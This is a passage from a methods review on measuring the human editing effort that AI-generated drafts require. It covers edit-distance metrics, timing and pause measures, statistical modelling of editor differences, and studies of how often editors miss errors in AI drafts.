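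Length may explain much of the difference. If a 10-word sentence needs 2 edits and takes 20 seconds, and a 40-word sentence needs 8 edits and takes 80 seconds, the number of edits and the total time are both four times as high for the long sentence, so they correlate perfectly. HTER is about 0.2 for both sentences, so it can't predict which will take longer. It is consistent with the time per word, which is also the same for both, at 2 seconds.

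A raw distance can therefore look like a good measure of effort because long texts take longer to edit and have more to change. Even if every draft in a study were equally bad, raw distance would still correlate with total editing time. To find out how much of a correlation comes from length, a researcher can check how well the draft's word count alone predicts editing time, and then how much adding the distance improves the prediction. Devatine and Abraham's tables have no row for length alone, so length could account for much of their correlations of 0.71 and 0.68.

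The two sets of results also use different correlation coefficients. Devatine and Abraham used Pearson's, which a few very long edits can raise or lower. Scarton and colleagues used Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the sentences and doesn't assume a linear relationship. A later comparison on other data gives a rough idea of how much this matters: Levenshtein distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with editing time and a Spearman correlation of 0.68. If using Spearman's also raises the correlation by about 0.1 here, it accounts for perhaps a third of the gap between the two sets of results for TER. A proper test would calculate both coefficients for both outcomes.

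Whether to divide by length depends on what the study is comparing. Suppose model A writes a 100-word letter that needs 10 word edits, and model B writes a 400-word letter for the same purpose that needs 20. If the edits barely change the length, HTER is about 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, so B scores better even though its letter needs twice as many edits and four times as much reading. The user needs only one letter, so a study of work saved should count the effort per letter. Dividing by length is more suitable when the models' texts should be about the same length, as in translation.

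Heavy cutting can push HTER above 1, because HTER divides the number of edits by the length of the final text. If the editor cuts B's letter from 400 words to 100, the 300 deletions give an HTER of 3. Dividing by the length of the draft instead gives 0.75.

Dividing total edits by total words, rather than averaging the scores of individual sentences, stops very short sentences from dominating the result. For example, one edit in a 3-word sentence gives 0.33, and one edit in a 30-word sentence gives 0.03. The mean of the two scores is 0.18, but the editor made 2 edits in 33 words, which is 0.06.

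### Weighting edits by meaning

None of these measures distinguishes a wrong fact from a clumsy phrase. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to do this with Knowledge-aware Editing Distance. They give a language model the draft and the final text, and ask it to list the edits that turn one into the other and score each edit. Adding or changing something that needs checking, such as a name, a technical term or a precise number, counts for 3 points. Adding or changing a common noun or an everyday idea counts for 1. Changes to the wording around these count for 0 to 2 points, and the distance is the total.

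One of their examples is a sentence that gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 K when it was 298 K. The Levenshtein distance is 2 characters, about the same as for a typo. But the editor has to notice the error and may need to look up the lab record. Under the new scheme, the correction scores at least 3 points, more than a substantial rewording.

Fang and colleagues tested the new distance on CoAuthor, a collection of logs from people writing with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The logs record when people revised the suggestions. The new distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for compression distance. The Spearman correlations were 0.79, 0.68 and 0.67.

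This is a real but modest improvement, and it supports a narrower claim than the name suggests. Editing time can show that changes with more points take longer, but not that they matter more. The missing "not" in the product warning reverses the whole message, yet the published rules would give it only 1 or 2 points as a change of wording, because it is neither a name nor a number. The wrong temperature would get more points.

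The scores also depend on how accurately the language model identifies the edits. The instructions that Fang and colleagues give it include a worked example in which the corrections to a draft about a protein add up to 6 points. One of those points is for changing "protein" to "The protein", but the draft already begins with "The protein". Similar mistakes can get into the scores, so a researcher who uses the method should check a sample of the listed edits by hand and run the scoring more than once.

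Fang and colleagues then use the distance to compare language models, without any human editing. They have the models continue 1,688 passages from human-written articles and measure the distance from each continuation to what the author wrote. This brings back the problem that HTER was meant to solve, because a good continuation that takes a different direction gets a poor score, even if a writer would have kept it.

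### Letting a model do the editing

Another way to avoid paying editors is to ask a language model what it would change. *From Model-centered to Human-Centered* (Ma, Qing and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called Revision Distance. GPT-4 reads a draft and lists the revisions that would bring it closer to a reference text or, if there is none, to GPT-4's own standard for a good version. The distance is the number of revisions, and each counts equally.

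Drafts of emails, letters and articles needed an average of 3.20 revisions when a weaker model wrote them and 2.79 when a stronger one did. In a second test, Ma and colleagues took 41 pairs of responses to writing tasks from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. The preferred response needed fewer revisions in 76% of the pairs, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Ma and colleagues call these preferences human judgment, but they come from GPT-4's ratings, so some of the agreement may only reflect GPT-4's consistency with itself.

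Neither test involved timing a person. Fang and colleagues later compared Revision Distance with the CoAuthor editing times and found a correlation of 0.31, about half that of Levenshtein distance. Counting a model's suggested edits seems to be a poor substitute for measuring human edits, at least with this method.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran nearly the same experiment with simulated and human editors. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and the editor adapted each summary for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The researchers tested whether two methods of learning from earlier edits would reduce the editing that later summaries needed.

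In a simulation with GPT-4o as the editor, both methods helped after a single example. With 30 human editors, one method brought no significant improvement. The other appeared to reduce editing, but everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspected they were tired. They concluded that neither method was worth using.

The simulated editor was more thorough and more predictable than the human editors. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the human versions. GPT-4o also rewrote summaries that were already suitable unless the researchers first asked it whether a summary needed editing. An edit distance based on these edits would overstate the work a draft needs.

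The human data has problems too. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers dropped 18 for working too fast and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of those 16 may have thought the summary was good enough, although Gröner and Chiou report that a less strict filter did not significantly change their conclusions. Newer models may imitate editors better than GPT-4o did, but we can't know that without comparing them with real editors on the same task. Until someone does, simulated edits are best for narrowing down a long list of prompts or settings before people do any editing, which is roughly how Gröner and Chiou used them.

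### Choosing a measure

HTER is a reasonable choice when the editor corrects sentence by sentence and mostly changes individual words, and it makes the results easier to compare with earlier translation research. The report should state which length the researchers divided by, whether they counted punctuation, and whether they asked the editors to make as few changes as possible. If the editors mostly fix word endings and spelling, a character-level Levenshtein distance gives a better idea of how small the repairs were.

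Emails, reports and other longer documents need a measure that can handle moved and pasted text. Compression distance does this, and the researcher should attach any source material the editor could copy from. Compression distance can miss deletions altogether, so the researcher also needs a second figure, such as the number of words the editor removed.

If factual errors in the drafts could do harm, no edit distance is enough by itself. A person can also check a sample of the changes and mark those that corrected a serious error. A meaning-weighted score can help them choose which changes to check first. This review takes time, but it would rank the "Do buy this product" edit first.

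Whichever measure researchers use, they should keep every draft and every corrected version so that they can later compute any of these distances, as well as any invented after the study.

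## Recording time and mental effort

The software has to record editing time as the editor works, because nobody can work it out later from the saved files. Editing time is needed to calculate how much work the AI output saved. It also includes effort that doesn't change the text, such as reading sentences that turn out to be fine.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Timing for a measure of work saved should start when the editor first sees the draft and stop when they approve the final version. Most editing software can also time each sentence. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, software recorded that professionals translating from English into Czech spent an average of 1.09 seconds per word on a sentence before changing anything, and 5.66 seconds per word in total. The time before the first change is mostly spent reading and planning, but it understates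 the mental work because editors also think while they type.

Sentence timings can miss the minutes an editor spends reading the whole document at the start or end. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) also logged when editors started and finished each document, and used those times to calculate the editors' speed.

Interruptions are harder to deal with. The Czech translators were told to take breaks only between documents, but one of their recorded times came to 1,482 seconds per word, which is too long to be thinking time. The researchers therefore capped the time before the first change at 10 seconds per word. In QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues removed any gap of more than five minutes between logged actions. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) dropped every sentence that took more than 250 seconds, about 2% of their data.

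These rules can give very different results. Suppose an editor needs 30 seconds to edit a 25-word sentence, including 10 seconds before the first change, and a phone call interrupts them while they are still reading.

| Rule | Four-minute call | Eight-minute call |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 270 seconds | 510 seconds |
| Count at most 10 seconds per word before the first change | 270 seconds | 270 seconds |
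| Remove gaps of more than five minutes | 270 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Drop sentences that take more than 250 seconds | dropped | dropped |

None of the rules can recover the true 30 seconds or distinguish a phone call from a long search for the right term. Dropping slow sentences is the riskiest, because it may remove a model's worst drafts and make the model look better than it is. A pause button in the software keeps some interruptions out of the recorded time. Researchers can also repeat the analysis under several rules. Sarti and colleagues found that their filter did not change their conclusions, but the Czech researchers warn that theirs had a significant effect.

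Researchers usually divide editing time by the number of words. As with edit counts, dividing by the length of the draft can make a wordy model look better than it is. Dividing by the length of the source text is safer because the source is the same for every system. QE4PE reports source characters per second, probably for a similar reason. For tasks with no source text, time per document is better.

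Even a very good draft takes time to read. The Czech study mixed an existing professional human translation in with the machine drafts, without telling the translators which was which. The translators changed little of the human translation but still spent 3.17 seconds per word on it, compared with 6.00 for translating from scratch, a saving of only about 47%. A better machine draft could save more than that only if editors trusted it enough to check it less carefully.

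### Slow sentences with few changes

Koponen, Aziz and colleagues (2012), in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, looked at sentences that took a long time to correct even though the editor changed little. Eight editors, six of them professional translators, corrected 1,484 Spanish translations of English sentences. The translations came from eight statistical and rule-based systems.

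From each editor's work, the researchers picked four sentences with a high time per word and a low HTER, and four others of similar length and HTER that the same editor had corrected at average speed or faster. That gave 32 slow sentences and 32 for comparison. They sorted the corrections on a scale of presumed difficulty, from capital letters and word endings up to idioms, punctuation and word order. The slow sentences contained more of the errors near the top of the scale. Punctuation ranks high because a missing comma can make a reader misunderstand the structure of a whole sentence.

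An editor may also take a long time on a sentence because of an interruption, such as a phone call, and selecting the slowest sentences makes it more likely that some were interrupted. But interruptions are unrelated to the kind of error in a sentence, so they would tend to hide the difference between the groups rather than create it. The comparison is small, and the researchers assumed the order of the scale rather than measuring it. Still, it supports the claim that editing time reflects some mental work that HTER misses.

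Editing time also ranked the systems better than HTER did. Judges at a translation workshop had already ranked all eight, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by average editing time and 0.74 with the ranking by HTER. With only eight systems, that gap could easily be smaller or larger in another study.

### Pauses, eye movements and self-reports

Keystroke logs offer a cheap sign of mental effort, since people often stop typing when they need to think. The researcher has to decide how long a gap counts as a pause. Routine typing can leave gaps of 150 milliseconds or more between keys, so Lacruz and colleagues chose a threshold of 300 milliseconds. They then calculated

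pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words

The exact threshold seems to matter little. Ratios with a threshold of 300 milliseconds correlated at 0.96 with ratios that used 500.

Lacruz and colleagues tested the ratio on five translation students, who corrected English translations that pre-neural systems had made of Spanish talks. The ratio correlated at 0.75 with HTER and at −0.71 with the students' ratings of how suitable each draft was for editing. Part of the correlation with HTER is automatic, because every extra edit is another chance to pause between keystrokes.

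Some errors can be fixed only by checking the source text. An editor can fix "he drink the coffee" without it, but "Helen Monica helps" could mean that Helen helps Monica or the reverse. The pause-to-word ratio correlated more strongly with the number of errors per word that required the source (0.56) than with the number that didn't (0.43).

Counting pauses works better than measuring the share of editing time they take up. Suppose an editor reads a sentence for 12 seconds and accepts it. The whole 12 seconds is one pause, so pauses make up 100% of the time. Another sentence takes a minute to rewrite, including 20 pauses of 2 seconds each, so pauses make up only 67% of the time. Measured by share of time, the sentence the editor accepted unchanged looks harder than the one that needed rewriting.

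In an experiment at Newcastle University, ten people, half of them with professional translation experience, corrected pre-neural machine translations of French news articles into English. In the quarter of sentences with the highest share of editing time spent pausing, editors paused 1.7 times per sentence on average, for 11.3 seconds each time. In the quarter with the lowest share, they paused 20.8 times for 2.7 seconds each, yet other measures suggested that the sentences in this quarter took more effort.

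An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers count them or average their length, assuming that people think about a word for as long as they look at it. This assumption is more plausible for reading than for editing, where someone may stare at one word while trying out replacements for another. Moorkens, in *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing*, found a very strong correlation between the number of fixations and editing time, so a researcher who already has the editing time learns little from counting fixations. The average length of a fixation is less closely tied to time, and in the same chapter it correlated strongly with technical effort.

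Self-reports of mental effort depend on people being able to feel a heavier mental load and put a number on it. They are very easy to collect, but editors who rate their effort after finishing a sentence may partly be rating how much they remember typing.

The Newcastle experiment compared seven such measures across 41 sentences. All seven correlated with one another, although the two based on pause length correlated negatively with the rest. Pauses per word, fixations per word and seconds per word agreed most closely and were the most consistent across editors. Self-ratings and average fixation length varied more. The professionals' ratings followed the time and fixation data more closely than the other participants' ratings did, though each group had only five people.

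The three measures that agreed best all tend to rise when a sentence takes longer to edit. They may agree mainly because longer edits contain more pauses and fixations, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that they measure mental effort separately from time.

Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023) reviewed the research after neural systems had become standard. In *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, they report that temporal, technical and cognitive effort correlate only weakly with one another. This may not contradict the Newcastle result. The Newcastle drafts deliberately covered a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, and the experiment mostly compared different signs of mental effort with each other. For drafts from modern systems, it is safer to record at least time and keystrokes than to assume that one can stand in for the other. An eye tracker is worth the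 trouble when the researcher needs to know where the editor looked, for example whether they checked the source before accepting a figure.

### How much time grammar tools save

Vadehra and colleagues measured editing time to find out whether grammar-correction tools help professional editors. They took 5,789 English sentences from two standard test sets and prepared three versions of each: the original and the outputs of GECToR and GEC-PD, two neural grammar-correction tools built around 2020. Eight editors at Scribendi, a Canadian text-editing company, corrected the 17,367 sentences with as few changes as possible. A different editor handled each version of a sentence, and editors working on a tool's output could also see the original.

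| Version | Seconds per sentence | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.16 | 1.91 |
| After GECToR | 26.82 | 1.57 |
| After GEC-PD | 27.46 | 1.67 |

The tools saved about 4 seconds per sentence, or 12% to 14%. Editors don't seem to have saved that time by accepting worse text, since the finished sentences scored 1 to 3 points higher when the editor had started from a tool's output. These scores use the test sets' own scale of 0 to 100, which measures agreement with reference corrections. But the averages in the table don't adjust for which editor worked on which sentences. If slower editors happened to get more of the original sentences, their slower pace accounts for part of the 4 seconds.

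Vadehra and colleagues fitted a linear regression to see which corrections take longest, predicting editing time from sentence length and the number of edits of each type. The coefficient for each edit type is the number of extra seconds associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in edits of that type. Rewording had the largest coefficient, at 10.15 seconds, followed by punctuation (4.55), prepositions (4.03) and verbs (3.37). The coefficient for spelling was 1.87 seconds. Sentences that needed no correction took 3.31 seconds less, in addition to the time saved by having no edits to make.

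These coefficients give the seconds added by one standard deviation more edits of a type, not by a single edit. If the number of rewordings per sentence has a standard deviation of 1, each rewording adds about 10 seconds. If the standard deviation for punctuation edits is 0.5, each one adds about 9 seconds. A common type of edit can therefore have a larger coefficient than a rarer one that takes longer to make. Vadehra and colleagues also conclude that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting has one of the greatest effects on time. That is plausible, but the 3.31 seconds comes from directly comparing two kinds of sentence, so it is hard to rank against the other coefficients.

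The model is too imprecise to predict the time for a single sentence. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.565 with the real times, and the average error was 16 to 19 seconds, more than half the time a typical sentence took. A version given only whether each edit added, removed or replaced something reached a correlation of 0.559, so more detail about the type of edit barely helped.

Vadehra and colleagues then used predicted time to rank 33 grammar tools and compared the results with people's rankings from earlier studies. In one of five comparisons, predicted time put the tools in almost the same order as people did. In two others, the order tended to be reversed, with longer predicted times for the tools that people ranked higher. A plain count of word edits matched people's rankings at least as well as predicted time in all five comparisons. They based the predictions on corrections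 that other people had written independently of the tools, so a tool could score worse for a good sentence with different wording. The recorded times are therefore more useful than the predicted ones.

### Better systems, fewer changes, similar times

The Czech study tested whether better machine translation makes editing faster. Fifteen professionals worked on eight documents, 99 lines in all, starting from a draft by one of 13 neural systems, a human translation, or no draft. Seventeen others then reviewed the results. The researchers ranked the systems by BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

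An earlier paper, *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016), reported that each extra BLEU point cut editing time by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%. The experiment used statistical translation systems deliberately made worse to different degrees.

With neural systems, a higher BLEU score still meant fewer changes, but its link to editing time was much less clear. The table shows three of the systems. Similarity measures how close the draft is to the edited version, where 1 means they are identical.

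| System | BLEU | Similarity after editing | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 |

M01 had the lowest BLEU score of the 13 systems, and editors changed its drafts the most, yet they finished them much faster than M11's. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.044 seconds more editing time per word across all the systems, but 0.514 seconds less among the eight best. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* treats these conflicting figures as a sign that the relationship is uncertain, and advises translation companies not to expect small gains in automatic scores to reduce editing time much. Editing was faster than translating from scratch for seven systems and slower for the other six. Reviewers in the second round weren't faster with the better systems.

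Part of the explanation may be that checking takes up a larger share of editing time as drafts improve. If an editor has to check every sentence against the source anyway, one fewer correction saves little time. But this can't explain why M11's drafts took editors almost twice as long as M08's, when they changed both by about the same amount.

The way the study assigned drafts may explain more. Each system's eight documents went to eight different people, so a slow translator who got a long document from M11 could raise M11's average a lot. The study clearly shows that fewer changes don't guarantee less time, but it can't reliably show which system saves the most time.

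### How much depends on the editor

QE4PE shows how large the differences between editors can be. Of the study's 42 professionals, 24 edited Italian or Dutch machine translations of the same English texts while software logged their work. The translations came from NLLB, an openly available neural translation system rather than a general-purpose language model. Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlighting suspicious words would speed up editing. Some editors saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on an error-detection model, NLLB's uncertainty, or places where at least two of three earlier editors had made changes.

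No kind of highlight made people consistently faster. Editors who were faster in a practice round stayed faster than the others, whatever highlights they saw. They improved the text as much as slower editors did, so speed wasn't a sign of carelessness.

The effect of highlights on editing speed also depended on the type of text. On biomedical abstracts, two-thirds of the editors who had worked with highlights were slower with them than when they later edited similar texts without them, taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led editors to check terminology, while those in social media posts mostly marked style problems that were quick to fix.

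The highlights also affected how much people edited. Italian editors changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. The drafts were the same in every condition. Each condition had only three editors per language, so some of the difference is probably personal habit, but Sarti and colleagues found the pattern consistent across people within each language. A study that compares two models should therefore use the same editing software and settings for both.

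A statistical model that allowed for both the translator and the sentence accounted for 93% of the variation in editing time. Without those two factors, it accounted for only 41%. If a comparison of systems ignores who edited which sentence, a system can easily look bad because its editor was slow.

### Separating the editor, the text and the system

Editing times are usually skewed, with many short times and a few very long ones. If five sentences take 10, 12, 15, 20 and 180 seconds, the mean is 47 seconds, which is longer than four of the five. Averaging the logarithms of the times reduces the influence of the long one, and converting that average back to seconds gives about 23.

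Logarithms also suit the differences between editors. A slow editor usually takes proportionally longer, perhaps twice as long, rather than 20 seconds more on every text. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a regression can treat "twice as long" as a fixed amount to add.

Suppose two editors, Ana and Ben, correct drafts of four documents by models A and B. The times are in seconds.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
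|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A: 100 | A: 150 | A: 200 | B: 80 |
| Ben | B: 160 | B: 240 | B: 320 | A: 200 |

Model A's drafts took 162.5 seconds to edit on average and model B's took 200, so B's drafts seem to take 23% longer to edit. But Ben edited three of B's four drafts, and the difference may be due to him editing more slowly than Ana.

Suppose Ben takes *k* times as long as Ana to edit a draft, and B's drafts take *m* times as long to edit as A's. On documents 1 to 3, Ben took 1.6 times as long to edit B's drafts as Ana took to edit A's, so k × m = 1.6. On document 4, Ben took 2.5 times as long to edit A's draft as Ana took to edit B's, so k ÷ m = 2.5. Multiplying the two equations gives k² = 4, so k = 2 and m = 0.8. Ben therefore takes twice as long as Ana, and B's drafts take 20% less time to edit than A's.

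Real times are never this tidy, so researchers estimate the same quantities with a mixed-effects model:

log(time) = average + editor + document + system + unexplained variation

The system term is the effect of interest. The model treats the editors and documents as samples from a larger population and estimates how much they typically vary. This limits the influence of a few observations. If an editor completed only two documents and was very slow on both, the model attributes some of the slowness to chance and moves that editor's estimate towards the average. The uncertainty in the result reflects the number of editors as well as the number of sentences, so even a thousand sentences edited by two people are weak evidence of how a third would perform.

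The model above assumes that the choice of system has the same effect on every editor's time. That may be wrong, since the bank translator was slower with drafts than without them, while three colleagues were faster. With enough data, a researcher can add a term that lets the effect of the system differ from person to person, but Ana and Ben's eight recorded times are far too few for that.

Averaging the logarithms of editing times can make the system that saves less work look better. Suppose model X's drafts take 30 seconds each to edit on ten sentences, or 300 seconds in total. Model Y's take 20 seconds each on nine sentences and 200 on the tenth, or 380 in total. The average of the logarithms converts back to 30 seconds for X and about 25 for Y, so Y looks faster even though its drafts take longer to edit overall. QE4PE instead used a negative binomial model, which can handle skewed times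 while modelling the average time itself. A study that uses logarithms should also report the plain average for each system, since an employer pays for the total hours.

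## Checking for errors that editors leave in

Suppose an AI-drafted letter gives the date of a meeting as 14 March, and the editor leaves it unchanged. The date may be right, or it may be wrong and the editor didn't notice. The editor may also have known that the meeting was on the 15th and decided that the error didn't matter in this letter. The edit distance is zero in all three cases. It is also zero if a draft contains "Do buy this product" instead of "Do not buy this product" and nobody notices.

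Editing time can't establish whether the date is right. An editor who spent 20 seconds on the sentence may have confirmed the date in a calendar or looked at the wrong month. An editor who spent two seconds may have skimmed it, or may have been at the meeting and known the date was right.

Someone other than the editor therefore has to find out which passages were wrong. The researcher can then calculate

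detection rate = known errors the editor corrected ÷ known errors in the drafts they edited

An editor who notices an error but replaces it with another mistake hasn't corrected it, so it helps to count failed repairs separately.

Minder and colleagues checked the 24 French abstracts that both of their groups edited. Starting from the same drafts, the language-technology researchers changed 417 passages and the translators changed 302. The translators' lower count therefore doesn't mean that they received better drafts. The table shows what happened to the passages that were wrong.

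| Wrong passages in the drafts | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |

The translators made fewer changes and left almost twice as many errors untouched. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have been following the usual advice to change only what is necessary, or may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see the errors. There were only four translators, so the gap may partly reflect individual habits.

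### Fluent text and missed errors

An editor who comes to a garbled sentence checks the source to find out what it should say, but a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning gives them no reason to check.

In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) had 28 English majors in Japan correct a Japanese translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs, produced by Google's neural system. In 2014, Yamada had given 43 similar students a translation of the same passage by Google's older statistical system.

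| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The neural draft led to a better final text, but each of its errors was more likely to remain after editing. Yamada's explanation is that students could easily spot the many untranslated words and broken sentences in the statistical draft. The neural system's mistakes were more like the students' own, and mistranslation was the most common kind for both the system and the students.

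The evidence for a lower detection rate is fairly weak. The neural draft had only ten major errors, different students took part in each year, and Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates was not significant. The students did make significantly fewer changes to the neural draft, but they rated the effort about the same.

Two sentences show how little the amount of editing reveals about the errors that remain. One said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", which the neural system translated as "moved to". Students edited that sentence less than average, and it accounted for 38% of the errors they left. The other said that Jobs "was credited in Toy Story" as a producer, and the draft said he had "become a member". Students edited this one more than average, but some changed it to say that he had invested money, which was also wrong. It accounted for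 another 14%.

Editors also miss errors in drafts from language models. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who prepared spoken descriptions of videos for blind and low-vision viewers, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from drafts by GPT-4o. In an origami video, the draft told the viewer to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and one of 13 editors corrected it. In a video about neurons, the draft gave the wrong position for a circle, and two of 15 editors changed the description. These cases show that nearly everyone who edits a draft can miss the same wrong detail, but the researchers singled them out because most editors had missed the errors, so they don't give an overall detection rate.

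### How often doctors miss errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 simulated messages, and four of the drafted replies contained planted factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors sent about two-thirds of the faulty replies without correcting the problem. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each faulty reply, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A survey of how helpful the doctors found the drafts would not have revealed these missed errors.

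Other studies have found better results. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, checked 50 drafts from a language model built for a hospital in Seoul. They found one invented statement, about a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Of the six doctors who edited that note, all but the least experienced removed the statement. The doctors had earlier written their own notes on the same cases, which probably helped. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

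The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term automation bias for relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. The rate at which editors detect errors in one hospital or one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

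Trust in AI output may also affect how much of it people check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it, with a rank correlation of −0.31. People may well overstate how carefully they check, so the true share could be lower.

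### Anchoring on the draft

Even a draft with no false statements can change what the editor decides to say. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting point someone else supplied.

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors to answer simulated patient messages themselves and then to edit GPT-4's replies to the same messages. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies differed significantly in content from the doctors' own replies, but not from the drafts.

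This doesn't prove that the doctors missed errors. They may have thought that the extra explanation would help patients, and a 34-word reply can leave out a lot. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors thought that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in one, death. Most of these drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. If a doctor would have written "come in today" but accepts a paragraph of home-care advice, the edit log shows no change.

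The doctors also agreed with one another more when they edited. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. This may just mean that the doctors were copying from the same draft, although greater consistency is usually a good sign.

Do and colleagues found a similar effect with an omission. A cooking video displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", which both versions of the AI draft left out. Of the 16 people who wrote their descriptions from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, compared with one of the six who edited the worse draft. The groups are tiny, but the result for the worse draft suggests that editors can also miss errors in clumsy text, perhaps because they are too busy fixing everything else.

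*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports evidence against strong anchoring, from a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier couldn't reliably tell whether a doctor's notes came from a consultation that had involved the chatbot. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly with and without the chatbot. These doctors were seeing patients, so they had more information of their own to rely on than Chen's doctors, who had only a written message. Asking people to form a view before they see the draft might reduce anchoring, though Chen's doctors had already written their own replies and still ended up close to GPT-4's.

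### Work passed to recipients

When the person editing an AI output misses an error, the next person may have to deal with it. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where creators used an AI tool to help make short news videos. An editor who reviewed the videos identified 15 major errors, 11 of which came from the AI tool. The creators had accepted those 11 and filmed the videos with them. A log of the creators' corrections would have missed these errors and made the tool look better than it was. The study can't show whether the videos had more errors than they would have had without AI.

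Survey evidence suggests that recipients can lose a lot of time to poor AI output. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that, as Fortune (2025) quotes them, "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance a task. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US workers, 41% said they had received workslop in the previous month (The Next Web, 2026). They estimated that each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to sort out.

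That is far more time than a sender is likely to save on most letters or memos. But the figure comes from people's memories of annoying incidents, and the definition covers empty work as well as wrong work. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also points out that employees were producing bad memos long before AI. To measure the extra work AI drafts cause, a study would need to record how long recipients spend on documents written with and without them.

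### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to put errors into drafts and see how many the editors correct. The researcher takes drafts that an expert has checked, then changes particular details, such as a date or the direction of a trend. As in real work, the editors should know that drafts may contain mistakes, but not where they are or how many there are.

The errors should vary in what an editor has to do to find them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers to test language models as reviewers, and its categories would also suit human editors. In some cases, the abstract and the results gave different values for the same number, so a careful reader could catch the error from the text alone. In others, the text misdescribed a figure, and only the image revealed the error. If editors catch the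 first kind and miss the second, they are probably reading the draft without checking the evidence.

A planted error also has to be consistent with the rest of the draft. If a letter gives the wrong fee in one paragraph and the right fee in another, the editor can spot the mismatch without checking the fee. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, carried all the errors in the AI's plan over into its draft, so comparing the two couldn't reveal them.

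Some editors should receive the correct version of each passage. Otherwise, someone who rewrites everything will seem good at finding errors. If 70% of editors given a wrong date change it, but 30% of those given the correct date also change it, some of the apparent detection is habit or guesswork.

Suppose ten editors each receive drafts with six planted errors. That makes 60 chances to correct an error, and they take 42 of them, a detection rate of 70%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *r* for the rate, *n* for the number of chances and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

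[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

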